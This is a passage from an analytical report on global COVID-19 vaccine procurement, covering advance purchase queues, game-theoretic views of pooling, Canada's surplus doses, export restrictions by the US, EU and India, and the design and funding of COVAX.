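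More money does not help a late buyer when others have already bought the early supply. In February 2021 the G7 governments promised more funds for COVAX, which was behind other buyers in the queue. Tedros welcomed the money but warned that "if there are no vaccines to buy, money is irrelevant", according to Chatham House, a British policy institute.

Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, estimated how advance purchases would affect the pace of vaccination worldwide. They assumed that factories could make enough vaccine to fully vaccinate 3 billion people a year, and divided the output according to the deals that countries had reported. High-income countries would vaccinate 70 per cent of their people in 11.5 months, while the world as a whole would take 23 months to reach the same share.

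A buyer can shorten its own wait by getting a better place in the queue, which pushes another country back, or by paying for more capacity, which makes the whole queue move faster. If the factory in the example made 200 million doses a month, the new customer would get its first dose in month four.

### Pooling or buying alone

Governments could instead have pooled their money, backed a wide range of vaccines and shared the ones that worked. Chatham House argues that this would have spread the risk of failure more efficiently than separate national portfolios. It describes what happened as a prisoner's dilemma, as does *Rethinking Global Vaccine Inequality*, by the business strategy professor Wonyong Oh. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

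Whether the label fits depends on the payoffs. Suppose two countries, A and B, can each either pool or buy alone. The table ranks the outcomes for A from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) in three versions of the game. B's ranking is the same with the roles reversed.

| Game | Both pool | A buys alone, B pools | A pools, B buys alone | Both buy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
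| Deadlock | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Assurance game | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better buying alone whether B pools (4 rather than 3) or buys alone (2 rather than 1). B reasons the same way, so both buy alone and get 2 when they could have had 3 by pooling. This fairly describes two rich countries that bid against each other for the same doses and could each lose access to the other's factories. Both would gain from an agreement that neither could break. The EU's joint purchasing shows that such agreements are possible, at least among countries with similar incomes and needs. Chatham House notes that even in the EU, larger members such as Germany may have felt they would have done better alone.

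In deadlock, A also buys alone whatever B does, but it prefers that outcome to pooling, so a treaty to pool offers it nothing. Rich countries were in roughly this position when they were asked to share with poor ones. Ahuja and colleagues calculated that high-income countries would gain $341 billion, after costs, from a worldwide pool that shared doses by population. If they bought for themselves, they would gain $651 billion if trade stayed open, and $573 billion even if export bans limited them to five vaccine candidates. Poorer countries other than Brazil, Russia, India and China would together gain more from the pool, $77 billion compared with about $40 billion without it.

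Those sums have two limitations. The model values a life in proportion to national income, so deaths averted in poor countries add little to the world total. It also counts only the benefit of vaccinating a country's own residents and leaves out infections that return from abroad.

Infections from abroad can turn the choice into an assurance game, in which each country prefers to pool doses if it trusts the other to do the same. *International Vaccine Allocation* (2023), a modelling study, found that alternatives to serving the donor country first could sharply reduce total deaths, while deaths in the donor country rose only slightly and occasionally fell. Sharing is in the donor's own interest when it reduces deaths at home, but a government that counts only those deaths will keep the doses if sharing would raise them even slightly.

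Chatham House's own description fits deadlock better than the prisoner's dilemma. Chatham House accepts that, in the short term, countries may avert more of their own deaths by vaccinating everyone at home than if all countries shared in proportion to population. Oh wants to shift governments from a "zero-sum" mindset to a cooperative one, but that will not change the behavior of a government that has correctly judged that it gains by buying alone. Someone would have to change its payoffs, for instance by making more vaccine available to everyone.

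The two-by-two game leaves out the choice to do both, by keeping national contracts and joining COVAX as insurance in case they failed.

### Did early orders create the doses they reserved?

The main defence of the early orders is that they increased factory output, which the examples so far treat as fixed. Companies normally wait for proof that a vaccine works before they build commercial-scale factories, which delays mass vaccination by at least six months, according to Castillo and colleagues. An early contract lets a company build sooner.

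Castillo and colleagues valued the capacity to make 3 billion courses a year at $17.4 trillion, or more than $5,800 a course, when buyers were paying between $6 and $40. They also found that extra capacity most helps those who would otherwise wait longest. Raising capacity from 3 billion to 5 billion courses would bring widespread vaccination forward by four months in rich countries and by nearly nine for the world as a whole. Alex Tabarrok, an economist on the study, wrote on the blog Marginal Revolution that advance commitments were worth $2.4 trillion if they had raised capacity from 2 billion to 3 billion courses. He did not show that they had raised it by that much, and he was assessing his own advice, since he had urged governments to make these purchases.

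If the defence is right, it changes the queue example. Suppose the factory opens in month one instead of month seven because of the early orders for 600 million doses. The new customer then loses nothing by waiting until month seven, because without those orders no vaccine would have been available before then, and the customer would have had to share the first doses with everyone else. Early buyers harm later ones only if they reserve more output than their money made possible.

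The main dispute is over how much output that was. Ahuja and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the study by Castillo and colleagues, thought the direct deals between governments and companies "probably did not substantially increase" the incentive to invest, because prices were close to cost. The deals helped mainly by reducing uncertainty and, in many cases, by paying directly for factories and trials. Ahuja and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, that this let the world finish vaccination three months sooner, in June 2022 instead of September. They also estimated that much larger investments would have allowed the world to finish by October 2021.

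Two US government contracts show how much the deals differed. In *Incentivizing wealthy nations to participate in the COVID-19 Vaccine Global Access Facility*, McAdams, McDade and colleagues (2020) contrast the AstraZeneca contract, which paid for trials, technology transfer and larger-scale manufacturing, with the Pfizer contract, which reserved 100 million doses but put no money at risk. They call deals like Pfizer's "vaccine grabs". McAdams told The World (2020) that the most important distinction was "whether your deal is grabbing vaccines or growing vaccines".

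This is a slightly harsh assessment of the Pfizer contract, since a guaranteed customer makes it easier for a company to raise money and secure supplies. Pfizer did build capacity at its own risk before approval, but Ahuja and colleagues note that this was not enough to serve the world in 2021.

The effect of such orders depends on the elasticity of supply, which is how far output rises when buyers offer more. If output can't rise, an order only changes who gets the doses, but if it rises easily, one country's order need not delay another's. Capacity at the end of 2020 exceeded early forecasts, which Ahuja and colleagues take as a sign that supply could respond even in the short run. The Duke Global Health Innovation Center judged that investment could expand manufacturing only up to a point and that manufacturing capacity would limit supply through 2022. Both may be right, since a company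 can add production lines within months and still run short of glass vials or lipids.

Governments could also have expanded supply more reliably by paying for capacity instead of a fixed number of doses, as Castillo and colleagues recommended. Under a fixed order, a company can save money by building a smaller factory and still earn the same revenue by filling the order more slowly. Reported deals typically specified a number of doses by a certain date, and deliveries were often late.

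The defence is therefore convincing for contracts that paid for factories and trials before anyone knew the results, but much weaker for orders that only reserved output. It also does not explain why the buyers who paid for factories ordered several times as many doses as they needed.

### Canada's surplus

Far more vaccines succeeded than buyers had planned for. By the end of May 2022, Canadian regulators had authorized six of the seven vaccines the government had chosen. Each approval obliged the government to buy a minimum quantity, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, and officials then used options to buy more from Pfizer and Moderna, partly to get booster doses and faster delivery.

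By that date Canada had paid roughly C$5 billion for about 169 million doses. About half had been administered. Another 32.5 million, worth about C$1 billion, were in storage, and most would expire by the end of the year unless used. The government had declared 50.6 million doses surplus. It had donated 15.3 million of these and was still trying to give away 21.7 million, and the other 13.6 million had expired. An official confirmed at a parliamentary hearing that the expired doses were AstraZeneca's, according to the record on openparliament.ca.

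Poor record-keeping made the waste worse. The national system for tracking vaccines was late, so officials monitored expiry dates on spreadsheets, and most provinces did not send them complete data. Canada's public health agency had identified the risk of a surplus in the summer of 2020 and expected to donate any leftover doses. The auditor general, Karen Hogan, criticized the agency's failure to limit waste but not the decision to sign with seven companies, which she called "a prudent approach given all the uncertainty back in 2020", as CP24 reported.

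She was right from Canada's point of view. The total bill was about C$130 per resident, and by late July 2021 the country had received enough vaccine for everyone then eligible. Her audit treats waste as a cost to Canadians. The harm to other countries is harder to calculate, because it depends on when the manufacturer made each surplus dose and who was next in the queue. A spare dose made in the spring of 2021 could have gone to a nurse in a country with almost no vaccine. By the spring of 2022, many governments were trying to give away surplus doses, and demand for them had slowed.

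## How export restrictions cut off deliveries

Even with a contract, a foreign buyer could receive doses only if the country that made them let them leave. The United States, the European Union and India were, with China, the largest producers of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021, and all three kept some of it at home. Only the EU did so through a published licensing rule. The US government relied on procurement law and the terms of its contracts. India's halt on exports mainly affected one company, but it did by far the most harm because COVAX was counting on that company for most of its early supply.

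### The United States: priority orders and contract terms

Bown (2022), in *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act*, explains how the Act's priority ratings pass from company to company. A vaccine maker with a rated contract must attach the rating to its own orders for filters, bags and chemicals, and its suppliers must do the same with theirs. Suppliers may not charge more for rated orders. If a supplier breaks a contract with another customer to fill a rated order, that customer cannot claim damages. Companies that refuse a rated order risk fines, and their managers risk jail.

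By the end of 2020, all six main vaccine developers in Operation Warp Speed had a priority rating, with Pfizer the last to get one. The effect on other customers could be abrupt. Catalent, which put vaccine into vials for Moderna and Johnson & Johnson, had to break its contract to bottle Tepezza, a drug for thyroid eye disease.

None of this prohibited exports, but companies could use inputs obtained under a rating only for the vaccine that the US government had ordered. *The Real Vaccine Procurement Problem* (Bollyky and Bown, 2021) reports that they also had to supply the government with hundreds of millions of doses before shipping any abroad. In December 2020 a health department spokesperson said that companies could sell excess doses to other countries once they had met their American commitments. This did little to help foreign buyers while those commitments took up the companies' output.

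Another restriction applied to doses that the US government already owned. Its contracts with Pfizer, Moderna, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson's vaccine arm, Janssen, barred it from using the products, or letting anyone else use them, "unless such use occurs in the United States", according to contract language that Vanity Fair obtained and MSNBC quotes. The clause was there to preserve the manufacturers' protection from lawsuits, according to Hot Air's *Why the U.S. still can't donate vaccines to countries in need* (2021). In effect, it banned the government from exporting its own stockpile, which may help explain why the United States was slow to share its unused doses that spring.

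The Trump administration justified these measures simply by saying that Americans came first, while the Biden administration cited shortages. In February 2021 the Biden administration extended Pfizer's priority to filling pumps and filtration units, which it called a "critical factor" in the company's plan to produce 200 million doses by May, as the law firm WilmerHale reported in *COVID-19* (2021).

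Foreign manufacturers saw the same measures as an embargo. On 16 April Adar Poonawalla, chief executive of the world's largest vaccine manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, asked Biden on Twitter to lift the "embargo of raw material exports". In May Emmanuel Macron called on the United States to end export bans on vaccines and ingredients. He said that "100% of the vaccines produced in the United States are for the American market", according to Common Dreams' *As EU Tells US to Export Covid Vaccine Doses Before Suspending Patents* (2021).

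The accusation of a ban was wrong, at least for ingredients. Bollyky and Bown report that supply chain data later confirmed there had never been a ban on exporting them. They think the shortage was inevitable once the world suddenly needed billions of doses. ABEC, which makes disposable bags for the tanks in which some vaccines are produced, was quoting a 16-week wait for new orders. But the US government had kept the terms of its priority contracts secret, and at first it did not deny the accusation. On 22 April a State Department spokesperson defended the supposed controls as part of a successful effort to vaccinate Americans. The White House's supply coordinator, Tim Manning, did not explain until days later that the Act "doesn't mean an export ban".

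Bollyky and Bown are right about the embargo, but their defence of the priority system is a little generous. Such a system may not cause a shortage, but it helps determine who bears it. American officials also knew much less about the needs of factories in India than about those at home. In late April the US government diverted filters from its own pending orders to the Serum Institute. In June it removed the priority ratings from AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, none of which had a vaccine authorized in the United States.

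The restrictions also affected where companies made vaccines. According to *The Covid-19 Vaccine Production Club*, a World Bank paper by Evenett, Hoekman and colleagues (2021), vaccine makers had concluded in 2020 that doses made in the United States were unlikely to leave it. Pfizer planned to supply every other buyer from its plant at Puurs in Belgium. Press reports said that Britain's health secretary, Matt Hancock, had vetoed a partnership between Oxford University and the American company Merck for the same reason. Bown (2023), in *The WTO and Vaccine Supply Chain Resilience during a Pandemic*, argues that the American government's failure to tell Pfizer and Moderna when they could export probably led them to expand more in Europe. American plants had supplied about 100 million doses by the end of February 2021, more than plants in any other country except China. By the end of the year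 they had made about 1 billion, while plants in the EU had made more than 2.5 billion. Other problems contributed to the slower American growth, including contamination at a large factory that made two of the vaccines.

### The European Union: export licences

On 30 January 2021 the European Commission began requiring authorization for vaccine exports under the EU's 2015 general regulation on exports. AstraZeneca had just cut its delivery targets for the EU by 60 per cent. The Commission suspected that companies were supplying other customers with doses they owed to Europeans, and it had no way to check.

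Under the scheme, a company applied for authorization to the member state where it made the vaccine. According to Covington's *EU Adopts Export Authorization Scheme for COVID-19 Vaccines and Their Active Substances* (2021), the member state had to refuse if the volume of exports threatened the company's ability to fulfil its contract with the EU. The member state normally had two working days to draft a decision, and the Commission appeared to have the final say. The rule covered only companies that had advance purchase agreements with the EU, and it exempted exports to many neighbouring countries and the 92 AMC countries.

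The European Commission said in its *Questions and Answers*, "This is not an export ban," and promised to restrict exports no more than was absolutely necessary. It also noted that it had committed €2.7 billion to developing and producing vaccines. The Commission had a political reason to act as well. Belgium had already drafted a law that would let it restrict exports of medicines, and a common EU rule made member states less likely to block shipments on their own.

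In early March Italy refused to let AstraZeneca send 250,000 doses to Australia. Morris (2021) reports in *‘A very, very slippery slope’* that the French and German health ministers defended the decision as a response to the company's missed deliveries. Australia's health authorities said the loss would not greatly affect their vaccination programme. The country had almost no COVID-19 at the time, so blocking the shipment probably caused fewer deaths than it would have almost anywhere else.

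It was also the only refusal. By 12 October 2021 member states had approved more than 2,700 requests, covering 832 million doses for 57 destinations, according to the EU's diplomatic service in *EU continues to play leading role in delivering vaccines to the world* (EEAS, 2021). The Commission tightened the criteria on 24 March, extended the scheme several times and let it expire at the end of the year. The scheme was the most formal of the restrictions, but it seems to have blocked the fewest doses. However, the licensing figures leave out any shipments that companies never tried to send because they expected a refusal.

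### India: the Serum Institute

India sent its first doses abroad on 20 January 2021, four days after starting its own vaccination campaign, and gave many of the early shipments away. But on 21 February Poonawalla announced that his company "has been directed to prioritize the huge needs of India" and asked other governments to be patient. In late March, as infections rose, the government froze exports of the Serum Institute's version of the AstraZeneca vaccine.

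The government appears to have halted exports through directions to the company rather than a published licensing rule like the EU's, so the start of the halt is hard to date exactly. A few shipments continued until mid-April, which may be why Bown, like Cooper and colleagues, dates the restrictions to that month. Exports resumed in October, at first mainly to countries in the region.

The government justified the restrictions by citing domestic need. India was entering a wave of infections far worse than its first, and most of its people were unvaccinated. Bown accepts that putting them first may have been right on public health grounds, but he objects that others had paid for the doses. The Indian government gave vaccine manufacturers no subsidies until April 2021. In 2020, Gavi had used Gates Foundation money to pay the Serum Institute $300 million in advance, half the price of 200 million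 doses. Both sides understood that the payment would build capacity to supply the AMC countries. Bown says that the government "confiscated" doses that COVAX had contracted for. The United States, by contrast, had paid for its own doses and made clear from the start that it would keep them.

Poonawalla also blamed his government for the shortage itself. In May he told the Financial Times that he had not expanded sooner because "there were no orders".

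### What the halt did to COVAX

COVAX had agreements with the Serum Institute for 240 million doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine and 300 million of Novavax's, which regulators had not yet approved, along with options on hundreds of millions more. The Serum Institute was supposed to supply 64 per cent of the doses in COVAX's first three rounds of allocation, which covered the first five months of 2021. AstraZeneca's other factories were to supply 30 per cent and Pfizer 6 per cent. Cooper and colleagues consider the reliance on one company reasonable, because perhaps no other supplier could have offered similar volumes so early. They add that some people had warned of an export ban, and that UNICEF had already had similar trouble buying protective equipment from India.

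The Serum Institute was due to supply more than 110 million doses before May, but only about 20 million had reached other countries through COVAX when shipments stopped. Some of the remaining 90 million were probably meant for India, which was also an AMC country.

From April to October the company made more than 600 million doses and exported none of them, according to figures from the analytics firm Airfinity that Bown cites. COVAX was short 90 million doses. Even if all of them had been meant for other countries, sending them would have taken no more than 15 per cent of the company's output. By Emanuel and colleagues' influenza standard, India had a strong claim to those doses in April and May, when its epidemic was at its worst. Its claim was much weaker by September, when reported deaths were far below their peak and exports were still frozen.

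COVAX went without shipments from India for longer than the export halt lasted. Its last shipment before the gap went to Syria in mid-April, and the next ones left for Tajikistan and Nepal in late November, more than seven months later. The Indian foreign ministry's records show how long some countries waited for more of the Serum Institute's vaccine through COVAX.

| Country | COVAX doses from India before the halt | Next COVAX shipment from India |
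|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.9 million | January 2022 |
| Ethiopia | 2.2 million | None by late February 2022 |
| Kenya | 1.0 million | None by late February 2022 |
| Sudan | 828,000 | February 2022 |
| Ghana | 600,000 | December 2021 |
| Mozambique | 384,000 | December 2021 |
| Nepal | 348,000 | November 2021 |

These countries still had some vaccine in the meantime, because COVAX looked for other suppliers. It signed agreements with Moderna, Novavax and Johnson & Johnson in May, and with three Chinese companies in June and July. But Moderna would supply only small volumes in 2021, and some of the other vaccines did not yet have WHO approval. By mid-May COVAX was already 140 million doses short. The poorest countries suffered most, since low-income AMC countries received 79 per cent of their vaccine in 2021 through COVAX and had few other sources. The halt also threatened the protection of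 people waiting for their second dose.

Customers who paid the company directly also went short of doses. By late February, Bangladesh had received 7 million of the doses it had bought, but it got no more of them until October. Britain received 5 million of the 10 million doses it expected.

### What trade law allowed

International trade law did little to prevent this. The main treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), generally forbids bans and quotas on exports. But Article XI allows a government to limit exports temporarily to relieve a critical shortage of an essential product, and Article XX allows measures necessary to protect human life or health. Another clause of Article XX, on goods in short supply, states that all members are entitled to an "equitable share" of the international supply, but a government that wants to keep vaccines at home can avoid this requirement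 by relying on one of the other exceptions.

The EU's scheme was perhaps the easiest to challenge, because its rules were written down. Evenett and colleagues report that legal scholars questioned whether its exemptions were compatible with Article XIII, which requires a government that restricts exports to treat all destinations alike. The exemption for the poorest countries was therefore a possible legal weakness. American priority orders and contract terms were harder to challenge, since the government was formally only buying vaccine.

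Even a successful challenge at the World Trade Organization would have come too late, because disputes there take years and its appeals body had stopped functioning. Evenett and colleagues conclude that there was "no effective legal deterrent" to export curbs. Only governments can bring cases, so COVAX could not have brought one itself.

### The production club

Fear of retaliation might restrain governments where the law could not. Evenett and colleagues examined this possibility in March 2021, just before India's halt. They identified a "club" of 13 vaccine producers: Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used trade data from 2017 to 2019 to trace 20 products needed to make or distribute COVID-19 vaccines. Club members bought 88.3 per cent of their imports of key ingredients from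 one another, compared with 68 per cent of their imports of all goods. The share for key ingredients ranged from 76.4 per cent for India to 98.7 per cent for the United Kingdom.

Because of this dependence, a government that stops vaccine exports to another member risks losing the lipids or filters its own factories need. Countries outside the club cannot retaliate in this way, so the dependence does not protect them from export bans.

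Evenett and colleagues doubted that the deterrent would work even among members. They compared it with nuclear deterrence in the Cold War, but noted that the club had many more than two members and no agreement to punish those that restricted exports. Governments could also restrict exports in ways that were difficult to observe. China, for example, had promised Turkey 10 million doses for December 2020, but only 3 million had reportedly arrived by January. A buyer can't tell whether a factory has broken down or a government has intervened. If the shortfall is large enough, the buyer may assume that a government is responsible and retaliate.

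The dispute between Britain and the EU is the best evidence that deterrence worked. Bown points out that Britain could have retaliated against an EU ban by withholding lipids that Pfizer and BioNTech needed for their European production. Despite its many threats, the EU approved exports of about 9.1 million doses to Britain in the first weeks of its licensing scheme, more than to any other destination. Fear of retaliation was probably not its only reason for allowing these exports, since a ban would also have damaged the EU's reputation as a place to make vaccines.

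Italy's refusal fits the reasoning about leverage, because Australia had little to withhold from the EU. Evenett and colleagues had found that Australia, Brazil and Canada were the only expected vaccine producers that were not already major suppliers of these products to the EU. The refusal does not fit the idea that all members of the club are safe from one another, since Australia was a member.

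India's halt is much harder to reconcile with deterrence. The Serum Institute depended on American equipment and was publicly pleading for more, yet the Indian government stopped exports to club members and outsiders alike. No country retaliated, and the United States sent India filters. Cutting off India's supplies would have been difficult during a catastrophic epidemic there, and it would have reduced the amount of vaccine available to everyone.

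Evenett and colleagues were more accurate about suspicion, since Poonawalla and Macron both took the shortage of American ingredients as proof of an export ban that did not exist. Evenett and colleagues were also right that countries outside the club would have no protection. Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya made no COVID-19 vaccines and few of the ingredients, so they had nothing comparable to withhold when the shipments stopped.

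## How COVAX was designed and why it lacked buying power

Countries that made no vaccines could not bargain by withholding supply, but together they could be a very large customer. COVAX's founders wanted to combine these countries' orders with those of richer countries in a single pool, the COVAX Facility, which 193 economies eventually joined. The founders expected a buyer that large to get early deliveries, to give manufacturers a reason to build more factories, and to get low prices, which the Facility did get.

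### Members and their terms

The Facility's main attraction for a country that could afford only one contract of its own was insurance, since the country would have a claim on whichever vaccines in a large portfolio succeeded. CEPI would pay for some of the research and production in advance, and Gavi would promise to buy the resulting vaccines.

Gavi first planned to make that promise to the whole industry by guaranteeing demand for any vaccine that succeeded. It based the plan on an earlier Advance Market Commitment (AMC) for pneumococcal vaccine, which donors launched in 2009 with $1.5 billion to top up the price of each dose sold for use in poor countries. Cooper and colleagues note that the legal arrangements for the earlier AMC had taken years to set up, and that Gavi reasonably decided not to attempt the same in a pandemic. The COVAX AMC kept the name but became a fund that donors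 paid into.

In a December 2021 brief, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières argues that an advance market commitment was the wrong model for COVID-19 anyway. Such a commitment is meant for a vaccine that companies neglect because the people who need it are poor. In 2020 every country wanted a COVID-19 vaccine, and manufacturers had more customers than they could supply. Without a general guarantee, Gavi had to negotiate with one manufacturer at a time, as rich governments were already doing with more money.

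The 92 AMC countries received donor-funded doses of whichever vaccines Gavi chose. Under the original terms, self-financing participants committed to buying enough for up to 20 per cent of their people and could not pick the vaccine. Britain, on behalf of several rich countries, pressed for an "optional purchase" arrangement, under which a country could decline particular vaccines if it paid a larger share of the cost in advance. Self-financing participants could also request enough for 10 to 50 per cent of their people. Cooper and colleagues report that the optional arrangement brought in several influential donors, some of whom linked cash donations to it. The arrangement presumably also left Gavi less sure how many doses it could promise to buy.

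### The allocation formula

WHO's framework set a first target of vaccinating 20 per cent of each country's population, roughly enough to cover health and social care workers, people over 65 and younger people with serious underlying conditions. In a white paper, Gavi (2023) explains how this led to the figure of 2 billion doses for 2021: 950 million for AMC countries, up to 950 million for self-financing participants, and up to 100 million for a "humanitarian buffer" to reach refugees and others whom national campaigns might miss.

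In each round of the first phase, every country was to receive doses in proportion to its population. Suppose a round has 60 million doses to share among countries with 3 billion people in total. That is two doses for every 100 people, so a country of 50 million gets 1 million doses. With a two-dose vaccine, that country reaches the ceiling of 20 per cent of its population after 20 million doses. No country was supposed to go above the ceiling until all had been offered enough to reach it. A joint taskforce of Gavi and WHO staff ran the calculation, and an independent group checked the result. India had separate rules because it was too populous to fit the formula.

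The formula did not count doses a country had bought elsewhere. In the round covering April to June 2021, it gave Britain 270,000 doses, although about 60 per cent of people there had had a first dose by June. Many low-income countries stayed below 10 per cent all year. According to Cooper and colleagues, officials defended the rule by citing the Facility's legal obligations to its paying members and poor data on other supplies, and were reluctant to penalize countries for finding vaccine on their own. But WHO was already publishing vaccination rates, and from September 2021 the taskforce used them to prioritize countries that were behind.

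Britain's share was tiny, and most doses went to poorer countries because most people live there. But equal shares are fair only if everyone depends on the same source. An earlier proposal would have allocated vaccines by need. *I Think From the Beginning, the Ambitions Were Compromised* (Nunes, Mckee and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 109 documents and 23 interviews, found that by September 2020 COVAX had replaced that proposal with a scheme that sorted countries by income, to attract rich ones.

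The humanitarian buffer had a different problem, which was legal liability. Manufacturers wanted whoever gave the injections to accept liability for any harm, as governments did. Médecins Sans Frontières, which runs clinics in the places the buffer was meant to serve, says that aid organizations could not take on that cost.

### The Itad review

Gavi's board commissioned the most thorough assessment of the design from the consultancy Itad, and Cooper and colleagues completed it in March 2023. The review covers March 2020 to the end of 2021. Between March and November 2022, they studied internal and published documents, ran web surveys and interviewed people involved in the scheme. They also interviewed 57 people for case studies in Brazil, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, India, Senegal and Vietnam. They graded each finding from 1 to 4 based on how many kinds of evidence supported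 it and how good that evidence was.

Gavi paid for the review, and Gavi and others involved in COVAX sent more than 250 comments on an interim version, but the review is still quite critical. A more serious limitation is that few representatives of AMC countries responded to requests for their views, so the review probably covers what happened in Geneva better than how the scheme looked to the countries that relied on it.

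Cooper and colleagues call the plan coherent and bold but conclude that its designers "underestimated the extent to which countries serve their own populations first". The designers knew that rich governments would also buy for themselves, but did not foresee how fast or how much they would buy, or how this would affect everyone else's supply. They had some warning, because by the time the design was final, the United States, the EU, China and Russia had all indicated that they would not buy through the pool. The founders also had the example of 2009, which they had set out to avoid repeating.

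### Rich members who bought alone

Gavi hoped that rich countries would buy through the Facility as insurance in case their own contracts failed. But a government that had ordered from five or more developers already had most of that insurance. The EU wanted enough vaccine for 70 to 80 per cent of its people, while the Facility offered enough for 20 per cent, with no choice of vaccine at first and no guaranteed delivery.

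As insurance, COVAX was more valuable to countries that were neither the richest nor the poorest. Médecins Sans Frontières reports that 28 Latin American and Caribbean countries and territories joined as self-financing participants and accounted for about a third of the doses Gavi expected to buy for all such participants. Brazilian officials saw COVAX as a useful backup, and in Colombia, joining an international scheme was legally simpler than buying directly from companies. These countries enlarged COVAX's purchasing pool but could not outspend the United States.

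COVAX's size also gave it little bargaining power during the shortage. A large customer can usually bargain because the seller fears unsold goods, but in early 2021 any dose that COVAX did not buy would have gone to someone else. The low prices it paid may even have put it at a disadvantage. Cooper and colleagues estimate that COVAX paid about $6.75 a dose for Pfizer's vaccine on behalf of AMC countries, while high-income countries paid $20.85 on average. Several people they interviewed believed that manufacturers put COVAX behind better-paying customers, although no company admitted it. Most of COVAX's contracts lacked enforceable delivery dates, so it could do little when doses arrived late.

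Low prices let donors' money buy more doses, but they were probably the wrong priority in 2021. Castillo and colleagues estimated that extra capacity was worth hundreds of dollars a course to the world, so saving a few dollars on each dose did not make up for months of delay. Paying more might have moved COVAX up the queue, or it might only have led rich governments to raise their own bids.

### Whether earlier money would have helped

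The AMC's money arrived well after the first large contracts. The table combines figures from Cooper and colleagues with figures from *Financing vaccine equity* (Agarwal and Reed, 2022), a working paper by economists at the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

| Date | Money for the AMC | Vaccine contracts |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | $300 million available, $2 billion sought | The United States and Britain had signed their first contracts in May |
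| August 2020 | Fundraising under way | The United States had rights to 800 million doses from at least six developers; COVAX had a contract only with the Serum Institute |
| December 2020 | $2.4 billion pledged, $400 million received | COVAX had binding contracts for 370 million doses, from the Serum Institute and AstraZeneca |
| January 2021 | More pledges sought | COVAX signed with Pfizer for 40 million doses |
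| June 2021 | About $10 billion raised | COVAX had added Moderna, Novavax, Johnson & Johnson and Clover |

Most donor governments needed approval from parliament or a ministry before they could turn a pledge into cash. Gavi's rules required it to have the money before it signed a binding contract, and its audit and finance committee at first refused to let it use Gavi's own funds to cover the gap. Gavi therefore signed non-binding agreements with some companies, and only some of these later became contracts.

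Agarwal and Reed argue that signing contracts late delayed deliveries. They compared the signing and first delivery dates of 367 contracts between governments and manufacturers, adjusting for the vaccine and the buyer's income group. On average, signing a month later delayed the first delivery by 0.43 months. Low-income countries signed about five months later than rich ones, which accounts for 2.2 months of delay. They waited another 1.4 months for reasons unrelated to the signing date, such as export restrictions. Late signing therefore explains about 60 per cent of the total 3.6-month delay. When Agarwal and Reed estimated the effect separately for contracts signed in 2021, when the queues were longer, the share rose to about 75 per cent.

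The Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, concludes that money must be ready on "day-zero" of the next pandemic. It cites Agarwal and Reed's suggestion that poorer countries could have entered the market at the same time as rich ones if the AMC had had $10 billion in March 2020 rather than June 2021.

Cooper and colleagues doubt that a lack of cash explains the delays in COVAX's deals. Some senior insiders told them that it had never held up a finished deal, while others insisted that it had. The large agreements with Pfizer, Moderna and Johnson & Johnson came months after substantial money was available, so something else must have delayed those. Possible causes include COVAX's own caution about risk, manufacturers' reluctance and the time it took to settle terms. For example, some people said that COVAX limited its January 2021 Pfizer contract to 40 million doses because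 the vaccine needed ultra-cold storage, which many poorer countries lacked. Others said that Pfizer would not offer more.

The statistical case for earlier funding is also weaker than the percentages suggest. The data cover only contracts that governments signed for themselves, so they leave out COVAX. They include very few from the poorest countries, which had signed only eight, half of them with no deliveries. Among contracts signed in 2020, the signing date made no detectable difference. COVAX signed for 370 million doses that year and still ran short, because India stopped exports and AstraZeneca's production was slow. Agarwal and Reed concede that rich countries might have outbid earlier buyers, and they call the Serum Institute contract an outlier.

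Early money would probably have helped most if Gavi had spent it on factories. Its advance payment to the Serum Institute expanded production, as Cooper and colleagues confirm, though most of the benefit went to India. Several such deals in different countries might have given COVAX a supply that no single government could stop. A larger fund that only reserved doses would have had to bid against the United States and the EU for the same output. Agarwal and Reed also acknowledge that rich governments may not want to finance, in advance, a buyer that will compete with them in the next emergency.

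### One supplier, and little technology transfer

The shortage of money also helps explain why COVAX relied so heavily on the Serum Institute. The company was cheap, had long experience of supplying Gavi, and could start expanding at once because the Gates Foundation covered the advance payment. Strive Masiyiwa, the African Union's special envoy for the pandemic, says he warned COVAX in January 2021 against depending on one supplier, and that COVAX vouched for the company's reliability. According to Médecins Sans Frontières, COVAX's internal forecasts in April 2021 still showed the Serum Institute providing most of its supply until September, up to 560 million doses. The charity says Gavi has not published any formal assessment of this risk. Cooper and colleagues found that Gavi had agreed to COVAX's initial design without fully analysing the risks.

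COVAX could have increased its supply through technology transfer, in which a developer teaches another manufacturer to make its vaccine and licenses the patents. The Serum Institute depended on such a deal with AstraZeneca. Beyond that deal, COVAX did little to promote technology transfer. One of its main design documents mentions it only once, in passing, because the designers assumed market forces would lead companies to build enough capacity. Gavi's purchase contracts did not require companies to share technology or patents.

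In 2020 and 2021, Brazil's government obtained nearly all its COVID-19 vaccines outside COVAX. In June 2020 it signed agreements for two public institutes to produce vaccines from AstraZeneca and the Chinese company Sinovac. The institute producing AstraZeneca's vaccine first filled vials with imported material and later made the active ingredient too, with about $350 million of government investment. By the end of 2021, 55 per cent of Brazil's doses had come through the two agreements, 42 per cent through direct purchases and 3 per cent through COVAX. But Brazil already had experienced vaccine manufacturers, which most AMC countries lacked, and nearly all the firms that could make new vaccines to international standards were already working on COVID-19.

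Critics wanted COVAX to require technology sharing in every purchase. Cooper and colleagues doubt that it had the leverage, and they are probably right about Pfizer, which had plenty of other customers. COVAX had more influence over the developers that CEPI was funding early in 2020, before they had a product to sell, and it could at least have asked them for more. Cooper and colleagues recommend tying direct funding and technology transfer to guarantees of access next time.

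### Who designed COVAX

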